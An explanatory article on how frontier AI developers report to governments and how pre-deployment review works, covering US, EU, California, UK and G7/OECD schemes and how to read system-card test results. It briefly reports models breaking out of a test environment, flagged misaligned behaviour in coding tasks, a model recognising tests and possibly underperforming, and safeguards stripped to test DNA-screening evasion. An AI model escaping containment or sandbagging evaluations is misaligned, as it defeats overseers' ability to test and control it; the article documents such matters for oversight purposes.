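# Reporting by developers of advanced AI systems and its relation to government review before release

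## What reporting and pre-deployment review are, and how both began

In reporting, companies that build the most capable AI models tell governments and the public what a model can do, which dangers the company looked for, and what it did about those it found. Some governments also conduct pre-deployment review, in which they examine a model before its release or have an outside body do so. Most current schemes of both kinds began in 2023 or later, and they differ in who receives the information, at what point in a model's life, and with what power to act on it.

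Public debate often runs together three arrangements: telling someone about a model, letting a government test it, and needing permission to release it.

Reporting only conveys information. California requires a company that releases a frontier model to publish a transparency report on it, among other duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. No official has to run the model or respond to the report.

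Testing lets officials examine the model itself. The US standards agency, NIST, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST could look for dangers and tell the company what it found, but it could not veto a release.

An approval requirement makes it unlawful to release a system until an authority has agreed. In China, for example, a provider may not open a chatbot to the public until the authorities have accepted its filing.

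A government can have the power to stop a model without requiring approval before release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, order corrections and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, goes through these powers article by article. The Commission can also order a model off the market. But a developer may still release a model in Europe without first getting approval, so the Commission has to notice a problem before it can act.

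### Why the developer knows more

The case for all three arrangements starts with the fact that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer chooses the training data, sets the training objectives and runs the first tests, including those with bad results. After release, it can see how people use the model. Outsiders see a finished product through whatever access the company offers, and they may not know a model exists while it is still in training.

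Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call this an "information deficit between industry and government". Their example is the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots). They compare AI with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products. They argue that officials without similar access to AI models cannot judge the risks for themselves. The lead author did the work at Google DeepMind, itself a developer, and two of the co-authors worked there, so the concern also comes from within the industry.

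In a more recent case, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Act's duties on developers had by then applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

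Reporting may also change how companies behave. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to learn from one another's failures and near misses, and to take more care when outsiders can check their claims. They infer this from aviation, healthcare and finance, and it has not yet been shown for AI companies.

Government officials, in turn, may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that no company knows, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that national security experts who receive a worrying report could propose further tests. This is one reason a government might want to examine a model itself. The other is that a report can cover only what the developer thought to look for and chose to write down.

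### Which models count, and when

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have mostly relied on a quantity that can be counted, training computation, which is the total number of arithmetic steps used to make the model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

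Two thresholds recur, 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26, ten times as many. Both count total operations, not operations per second. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made a computing cluster itself reportable if it could perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in 11 to 12 days. Real training falls well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum, so it would take longer.

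The EU uses the lower figure, 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and places it in a class with extra duties, under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), though the Commission may also designate models below it. California uses the higher figure. Its total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model can therefore exceed the EU threshold without reaching California's.

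Computation is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and so knows early which rules will apply. But it measures effort rather than ability. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match older models above it. As hardware gets cheaper, ordinary models cross a threshold that lawmakers meant for exceptional ones. To account for these changes, the AI Act has the Commission amend the thresholds when necessary. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

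The alternative is to measure what a model can do. A US order of June 2026 does this with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities instead of a count of operations. This measures the feared capabilities more directly, but Linklaters (2026) warns that developers may not know where the threshold lies until the government has decided that a model is over it.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular thing, such as find and exploit a flaw in software. Red-teaming is the adversarial version, in which testers attack a system to expose flaws and harmful behaviour. Safeguards are the measures that keep people from using a dangerous ability. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, limiting who gets access, and guarding the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. A model may be able to help with a cyberattack and still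 refuse every such request. The Biden order therefore counted a model as potentially dangerous even if its safeguards were meant to block the dangerous use. A test measures the model's ability if the safeguards are switched off, and how well they protect against misuse if they are on.

Which models a duty covers depends on when it begins as well as on its threshold. Release means making a model available to people outside the company. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, for research, testing or writing the company's code, and it can begin long before release or continue without one. A duty that begins only at release does not cover a model used only internally, however capable it is. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach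 the market. In California, by contrast, a developer's published safety framework has to explain how the company governs internal use.

### From model cards to the White House commitments

Developers were writing reports before any government asked for them, and each company decided for itself what to include. In the late 2010s, researchers introduced the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and covers such things as its training data, intended uses and test scores. The system card developed from it and is longer, also covering risks and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues noted that by 2024 the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini were publishing some of the information that a fuller reporting scheme would need.

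In July 2023 the White House made this practice a voluntary commitment. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that signed up as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, three of which concern reporting and review. The companies agreed to red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts, for dangers that included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also agreed to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and to publish a report on each significant new public release, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

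The promise was limited in several ways. It applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so it didn't cover GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies had to report only on public releases, not on models used internally, and they could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if they judged publication irresponsible. No agency was responsible for checking whether a report was complete, and companies could choose the outside experts. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

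### The Biden order

The first binding rules came three months later, on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). The order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broad model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

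Companies had to keep the federal government informed about three things:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department set more detailed criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

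This requirement went further than the July commitments, especially in its timing. Companies had to report on training they were still planning, so officials could in principle prepare for a model before it existed. The reports went to the government rather than the public, so companies had less reason to leave out sensitive results.

Even so, it was a reporting scheme, and the reporting clause did not make companies wait for an answer before release. Linklaters describes the order as having also imposed testing requirements on developers, but the clause itself required only information. Until NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming, companies were to hand over the results of whatever tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and a few other dangers, so a company that tested less had less to report. Elsewhere the order did prepare for government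 testing, for instance by directing the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI.

### The Bletchley understanding on testing

Two days after the signing, Britain opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers reached an understanding on testing. China had joined the summit's general declaration on AI risks the day before, but the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the testing statement, does not list it among the participants.

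Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that only the companies had been testing new models for safety and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework", according to Rappler. In a press release, the UK Government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

The participants accepted something more modest. Governments recognised a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", before and after deployment and within their own legal frameworks. That wording would allow a government to leave the tests to someone else. The chair's summary of the whole summit, also from the UK Government (2023), used the stronger phrase "state-led testing". Neither version gave a government the right to demand a model or block its release, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety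 testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models would undergo testing, or when. The summit's lasting result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, launched there to prepare to assess the next generation of models. Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it still tests models by agreement with their developers.

### Revocation and what replaced it

President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, ending the reporting duty it had created less than fifteen months earlier. The revoking order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists 78 items on subjects from refugees to oil drilling. The AI order is the 59th, with no specific reason given for revoking it.

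Compulsory reporting returned through legislation, which takes longer to repeal. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They became enforceable a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Neither is in force yet. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois's takes effect during 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

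Meanwhile, the US federal government has returned to the subject with the June 2026 order, which invites developers to give it early access to their models for testing and rules out compulsory preclearance. Senators have considered a draft bill that would go much further, letting the federal government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

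The table sorts the schemes in force in December 2026 by type. The European Commission's power to evaluate a model fits none of the rows, because developers cannot refuse an evaluation but the Commission decides case by case whether to carry one out.

| Type | Schemes in force, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Voluntary report | Hiroshima framework, the OECD's questionnaire for the G7 |
| Compulsory report | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 |
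| Voluntary testing | United States: agreements with developers and the June 2026 order; Britain: AISI |
| Approval | China's filing system for public chatbots |

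## What a report on an advanced AI system contains

President Biden's order required "information, reports, or records" on the training of powerful models, but it did not specify what those had to contain. Kolt and colleagues noted this in 2024 and proposed a fuller list of what developers should report, sorted into three categories, with recipients for each. The proposal is not binding, though its categories broadly fit the Biden order, the AI Act and a British plan for risk reporting.

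### Categories and recipients

| Category | What the developer would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical reports and system cards, with more on training techniques and resources; current and upcoming training runs, including computation, data and objectives; current and expected uses, with usage statistics | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, by the company and by outsiders, before and after release; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack or weapons development | Governments, other developers, independent experts |
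| Mitigations | Training and safeguards against misuse; monitoring; security, staff and customer screening, and audits, including occasions when these failed or the company did not adopt them | Governments, other developers, independent experts |

The split exists mainly because a company will not willingly describe its training methods if its competitors will read the description. It can, however, warn them about an accident without revealing how it built the model. Under the proposal, an incident report would describe the hazardous use and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computation and data.

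Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity, and they expect it to encourage companies to take part and to stop others from benefiting without contributing. The independent experts, from universities and civil society, would advise governments on what the reports mean and what to ask for. Both the experts and the government bodies would need tight information security, and the government bodies would also need technical competence, independence and the legal authority to respond.

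Two appendices apply the scheme to cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, only a government would learn which data centres and software a training run used, and what known flaws the software had. The government, competitors and experts would all see the results of attempted break-ins and full reports on any theft of the model's weights. In biology, only a government would receive the list of biological data used in training. All three groups would see whether the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and how much it added to what people could already do without AI.

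Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a new method for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safety measure, which competitors should hear about, but it may also be a valuable trade secret. They do not settle which category it belongs to.

The split also follows commercial sensitivity more closely than danger, since evidence that a model can help with a biological weapon would reach more people than the address of a data centre. The proposal acknowledges that reports could leak to malicious actors and suggests that a developer might tell only some government agencies about the most dangerous capabilities. It has no similar restriction for the participating companies and experts.

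The general public is not among the recipients, so developers could include details that they would leave out of a system card.

A company that must hand over its test results may prefer not to run a test if it fears lawsuits or bad publicity. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith and penalties for those that deliberately or negligently misreport. They would also let companies report anonymously to competitors and experts, though not to governments. Readers might still guess which company had run a particular set of tests.

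### What makes a test result usable

Readers need to know how a model was tested to interpret its score. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) contains most of the information they need. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, examined OpenAI's model in the three weeks before its release on 17 November 2026. The model scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about three percentage points lower than the new one. The new model is therefore far better than the experts at this kind of question, but only slightly better than its predecessor.

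Even the three-point rise over GPT-6 Astra should be interpreted cautiously, because it is no larger than the spread among variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio tested four variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%.

A report that says only "biology evaluation" doesn't show whether the model was tested on recalling facts or doing research. Besides asking the model questions about viruses, SecureBio had it work alone as an agent on long tasks, rebuilding published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. The model achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published results across these tasks.

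A report should say how many times testers ran each task and whether the score is an average or the best result, because models give different answers on different tries. If a model succeeds one time in ten, a tester who runs the task once will probably see it fail. An attacker who makes ten independent tries has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of at least one success. SecureBio ran its virology test at least ten times.

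**Tools and help.** A model with a web browser, specialist software or further training in the subject can do more than the same model answering from memory. Kolt and colleagues' biology appendix asks developers to describe such additions. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. OpenAI suggested ways for SecureBio to draw out the model's full ability, while SecureBio kept control of its own methods.

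**Safeguards.** One of SecureBio's tests measured whether GPT-6.2 Astra could evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The model refused every request with its normal safeguards on, but refused none and scored 69.8% with all its biological safeguards removed. OpenAI also supplied a version that was still trained to refuse but lacked the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. An early version of this kind refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all.

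OpenAI repaired the fault after SecureBio reported it, and the updated version refused everything. A tester who saw only the normal product would have missed the weakness, because they would have recorded 100% refusals both before and after the repair. The weakness mattered because users sometimes bypass classifiers, and companies sometimes switch them off for trusted customers.

Refusals also complicate scoring. SecureBio left refused questions out of its virology scores. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the rest correctly, its score by that method is 60%, but a user who asks all 100 gets only 30 correct answers. A report has to make clear whether its scores count refused questions.

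Developers set thresholds in advance, and crossing one is supposed to trigger stronger precautions. OpenAI uses two levels, High and the more serious Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests used to assess High from those used to assess Critical and those included only for information, so readers can see which results bear on whether the model has reached a threshold.

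*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post reviewing the release, gives the final ratings. OpenAI rated both models in the release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. Readers cannot tell from the rating alone whether Sol missed that threshold by a little or a lot. A report also needs to give the margin between the result and the threshold, and some idea of how much the result might vary if someone repeated the test. A model nine points below a threshold is safely below it if repeated tests differ by two points, but perhaps not if they differ by ten.

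Readers need more than a ratio to judge the risk that remains in a system. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but readers also need to know the number of flags and the rule for raising one.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz worries that such a model could deliberately underperform.

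Lawmakers could require all these details, or ask only for adequate evidence and let companies decide how to supply it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) weighs this choice for AI regulation in general. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but leave companies less certain of what the law requires. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

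Tests seem a poor subject for fixed reporting rules. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) identifies three that were new to its author. In one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support its hypothesis. A law listing approved tests in 2024 could not have included it. But questions about attempts, tools and safeguards apply to almost any test, and a law could set those questions much sooner.

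### Why reporting should start below the danger level

Kolt and colleagues leave open when a developer should report. A report could be due on a date, such as a set number of weeks before release, or when a system reaches a set level of capability or risk. They think such a level may be harder to define than a date. If lawmakers choose a level, they should set it below the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

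One reason is time. Officials have to read the report, perhaps run tests of their own, and decide what to do, and meanwhile the developer keeps improving the model. Another is that tests can understate ability, since users may later find better prompts or tools than the testers had. A rough formula for the reporting level is therefore:

reporting level = unacceptable level − (monthly progress × months needed to respond) − likely understatement

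Suppose a score of 80 on some test would mean unacceptable risk, scores rise by 3 points a month, officials take four months to respond, and the test may score a system 5 points too low. Scores would rise 12 points while officials respond, so the developer should report at 80 − 12 − 5 = 63. These numbers are invented, and real progress is less steady, but the developer would need to report earlier if progress were faster or officials were slower.

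Companies' incentives also favour setting the reporting trigger below the level that a system should not reach. If the two are the same, a developer that files a report is admitting that it has built something it should not have, and it will be tempted to treat a doubtful test result as a pass. A lower trigger makes reporting more routine but also produces more reports about harmless models, and Kolt and colleagues warn that the recipients may lack the staff to analyse the reports they get. The trigger should therefore not be so low that officials receive more reports than they can use.

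OpenAI came close to early reporting in August 2026, when it published a notice about Astra, which was then unreleased. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity, and OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". That conclusion requires less evidence than confirming that a model has those capabilities, and OpenAI published the notice soon after reaching it. Still, OpenAI chose the timing and wording itself, and it acted because it was uncertain about its higher threshold, not because Astra had reached a separate, lower threshold for reporting.

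OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating, under what it called its strongest safeguards yet. So in OpenAI's system, Critical describes a level of ability and does not by itself rule out release. A report that a model has crossed a capability threshold is not enough to determine whether the risk is acceptable, because that also depends on the safeguards.

### A worked example: Claude Mythos 5.2 and biology

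Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced two versions of a single model on 9 November. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its second threshold for biological risk.

Part of the evidence was a trial in which people used Mythos to write reports on set scenarios, and graders scored the reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings, which the table sorts into the fields described above. The right-hand column lists what the quoted passages leave out, though the full card may supply some of it.

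| Field | Anthropic's findings | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reports on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths | The instructions; how graders combined their marks into an overall score |
| Attempts | 16 participants in each scenario | The number of reports; the spread of scores |
| Tools and help | At least one team of phage experts; teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools | Which tools they had; how much the trouble lowered the scores |
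| Safeguards | Looser on Mythos than on Fable | Which safeguards were on during the trial |
| Comparison | An estimated 15 working days to reproduce the reports without Mythos; 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5 | Results from a group working without the model |
| Threshold | CB-2, not reached | The score that would count as reaching it |
| Margin | No report so far above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The distance from 3 to the threshold |

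At eight hours per working day, 15 days come to 120 hours. In the phage scenario, 13 of the 16 people thought that they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos, and 14 of 16 thought so in the rare-earth scenario. These are opinions about what would have happened, from graders and from people who had just used the model. A control group doing the same task without it would give firmer evidence. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days could also come partly from longer or more elaborate reports, which would take more time to reproduce whether or not they were more dangerous.

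The low feasibility scores suggest that the model's abilities are limited. Anthropic found it highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The scores are harder to interpret because the teams had trouble with the tools, and better software might raise the scores without any change to the model.

The most serious gap is the lack of a threshold score. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher score would have changed that conclusion. The review summarizes how such decisions are made: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz grants that most of the decisions are good, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

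The same review also disputes Anthropic's judgment that the model had not reached a threshold concerning autonomy. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was already speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Without a stated number for the threshold, readers have no agreed way to show that either side is wrong.

### Reports on a company and reports on a model

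System cards cover particular models, but developers also publish documents about their general practices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, names the areas in which the company watches for severe harm, such as biological and chemical weapons and cyberattack. Officials can learn from such a document which dangers a developer tests for, what it has promised to do when a model crosses a threshold, how it protects its weights and who can delay a release, if the company has chosen to include this information. The same document may apply to several successive models, including ones the company never releases.

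A general account of a company's testing cannot show what a particular model can do or whether staff followed the procedure when testing it. SecureBio's discovery about refusals concerned a single version of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. An accurate yearly description of OpenAI's practices could still have left out the fault. A report on a model therefore has to identify the exact version and date of each test. OpenAI includes a change log in its GPT-6.2 card.

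A report on one model has a corresponding weakness. SecureBio's results show that OpenAI fixed the problem before release, but not whether the company would have postponed the launch if the fix had failed. That depends on who had the authority to stop the launch and what rules they were following, information that belongs in a report on the company.

Regulators need to know whether they are asking for a report on a developer's practices or on a specific model. The Hiroshima framework mostly covers practices, while the EU's Model Report covers a specific model. A report on practices can tell an official whether a company has a process for handling dangerous capabilities. To find out whether an upcoming model has such a capability, the official needs a report on that model and has to be able to trust the tests in it.

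## Voluntary reports on company practice: the G7 and OECD Hiroshima framework

The Hiroshima framework is the main international scheme for reporting on a company's practices. It is a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs for the G7. The OECD publishes the answers online. By late November 2026 it had published 60 reports, from organisations as different as OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

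### The code of conduct and the questions

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. That December their digital ministers adopted a package that included a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study that the Brookings Institution published. The code is voluntary and has 11 actions. In short, developers should:

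1. identify and reduce risks throughout a system's development;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. invest in security, including protection against insiders;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content;
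8. do research on safety and on risks to society;
9. build AI that helps with global problems such as climate change and health;
10. support international technical standards;
11. control the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code covers much the same ground as the White House commitments of July 2023, and as with those commitments, nobody was at first responsible for checking whether companies followed it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers promised to monitor the code's use, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire to do so. Twenty organisations tested the draft between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the finished version on 7 February 2025.

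That first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven groups, and each group corresponds to certain actions in the code. In May 2026 the OECD replaced it with version 2.0, which keeps the groups but has 31 numbered questions.

| Question group | Actions in the code | Questions in 2025 | Questions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
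| Identifying and evaluating risk | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Managing risk and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Public reporting on AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Company governance and incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research on safety and social risks | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Benefits to society | 9 | 4 | 2 |

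The new form is not as much shorter as these totals suggest, since many of its questions have several parts.

### Who can report, and what the OECD checks

An organisation can take part if it develops or deploys advanced AI systems and is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The term "advanced" excludes very little, so the framework covers far more than frontier models. As Bogen and colleagues report it, the OECD's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which would include a spam filter. The definition has no computation threshold like those in the EU and California.

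An organisation fills in the form online and confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD officials then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes the whole report under the organisation's name.

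Because everything submitted becomes public, the OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential information. A developer therefore cannot use the framework to tell governments what the Biden order required it to report, such as a planned training run or a weakness in its security.

The OECD's website lists organisations that commit to the code and complete the form, with their logos, under the "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD stresses that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It may remove an organisation that has not reported for over a year, ignores a request for more information, or is found to have acted inconsistently with its report. The last ground for removal gives organisations some reason to keep their promise of accuracy, but the OECD does not verify the answers, so an employee, a journalist or a regulator would probably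 have to discover the discrepancy first.

### How specific the answers are

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on 15 April 2025, and their answers to the same questions look very different. Bogen and colleagues list OpenAI's report at 30 pages and Anthropic's at 10. Microsoft's was the longest of the first year, at 60 pages. The table compares three answers from the OpenAI and Anthropic reports, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

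| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | Models rated High need sufficient safeguards before release; models rated Critical need them before further development. OpenAI ranks other risks by likelihood and impact | See the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub |
| How it tests a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage" | Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages and had access for several months | See the hub's section on internal and external risk assessments |
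| Whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's answers contain more information, but the figures for GPT-4o cover only how many people tested the model and how many languages they spoke. The testers' findings are in the system card. The answer on risk gives the consequences of a High rating but does not define the level of ability that leads to one.

Anthropic answered most questions by naming a section of its website's Transparency Hub. It referred readers there even for "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?", a question that a simple yes or no would have answered. It gave more detail about training, saying that all staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, when they join, and have security and privacy training every year.

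Anthropic's hub and system cards contain a good deal of information, so its short answers do not mean that it disclosed less overall. But a company can rewrite its web pages at any time, so someone comparing its practices in 2025 and 2026 may find only the later version. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations answer within the form, even if they have to copy the text from elsewhere.

The two companies' answers to the third question are directly comparable but contain almost no information. Both companies use incident reports, but neither says how many it received or whether any led to a change.

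### The first round and what the OECD made of it

Published counts of the first-round reports differ because they come from different dates. Organisations had filed 19 reports by 23 April 2025, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls these the "first responses" in its *Reporting Framework*. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed the 20th on 28 May. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito, came out that September and covers those 20 organisations. Four more reports had arrived by 18 November, bringing the total to the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied. The Indian company Infosys filed the 25th on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now gives 25 as the number analysed, but five of those reports were filed after the analysis appeared.

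The OECD (2025) said that many of the 20 organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how a model behaves. According to a summary by the regulatory news service MLex (2025), larger developers tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and passed information to clients through contracts. The answers varied widely, which Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed partly to the unstructured form. Hersey also noted that organisations emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI, although the framework belongs to the G7.

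These findings describe what organisations wrote about themselves. They are also weak evidence that practices were improving, because there was no earlier round of reports to compare them with.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. Besides reading the 24 reports, they collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or might use it. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), while the rest took a mixed or different approach. Answers to the same question could therefore cover quite different things.

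Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. Many described red-teaming, but they rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether it worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the wording of the questions, since "Does your organization do X?" can be answered with little more than a yes. On privacy, for example, organisations usually confirmed that they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

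The study also found that the companies with the most resources were not always the most informative. Some developers of large general-purpose models, who face the most public scrutiny and have the staff to answer in detail, relied on documents they had already published. Smaller organisations had fewer such documents and more often answered directly.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026 in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more kinds of organisation to take part, especially small and medium-sized ones (OECD, 2026). Deployers could already report under the first version, but the OECD had written it with developers in mind, and some participants found large parts of it irrelevant. TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections "not applicable" because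 it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

Organisations now begin by stating whether they are model developers, application developers (who build products on top of models), deployers or something else. Each question is labelled with the roles it is meant for. The question on sources of training data, for instance, is recommended only for model developers.

The other large change in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is the use of tick boxes. An organisation can tick internal red-teaming, red-teaming by an independent third party, public benchmarks and more than a dozen other ways of finding risks. The organisation also states whether a national AI safety institute took part. Free-text fields follow many of the boxes, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one carries it out.

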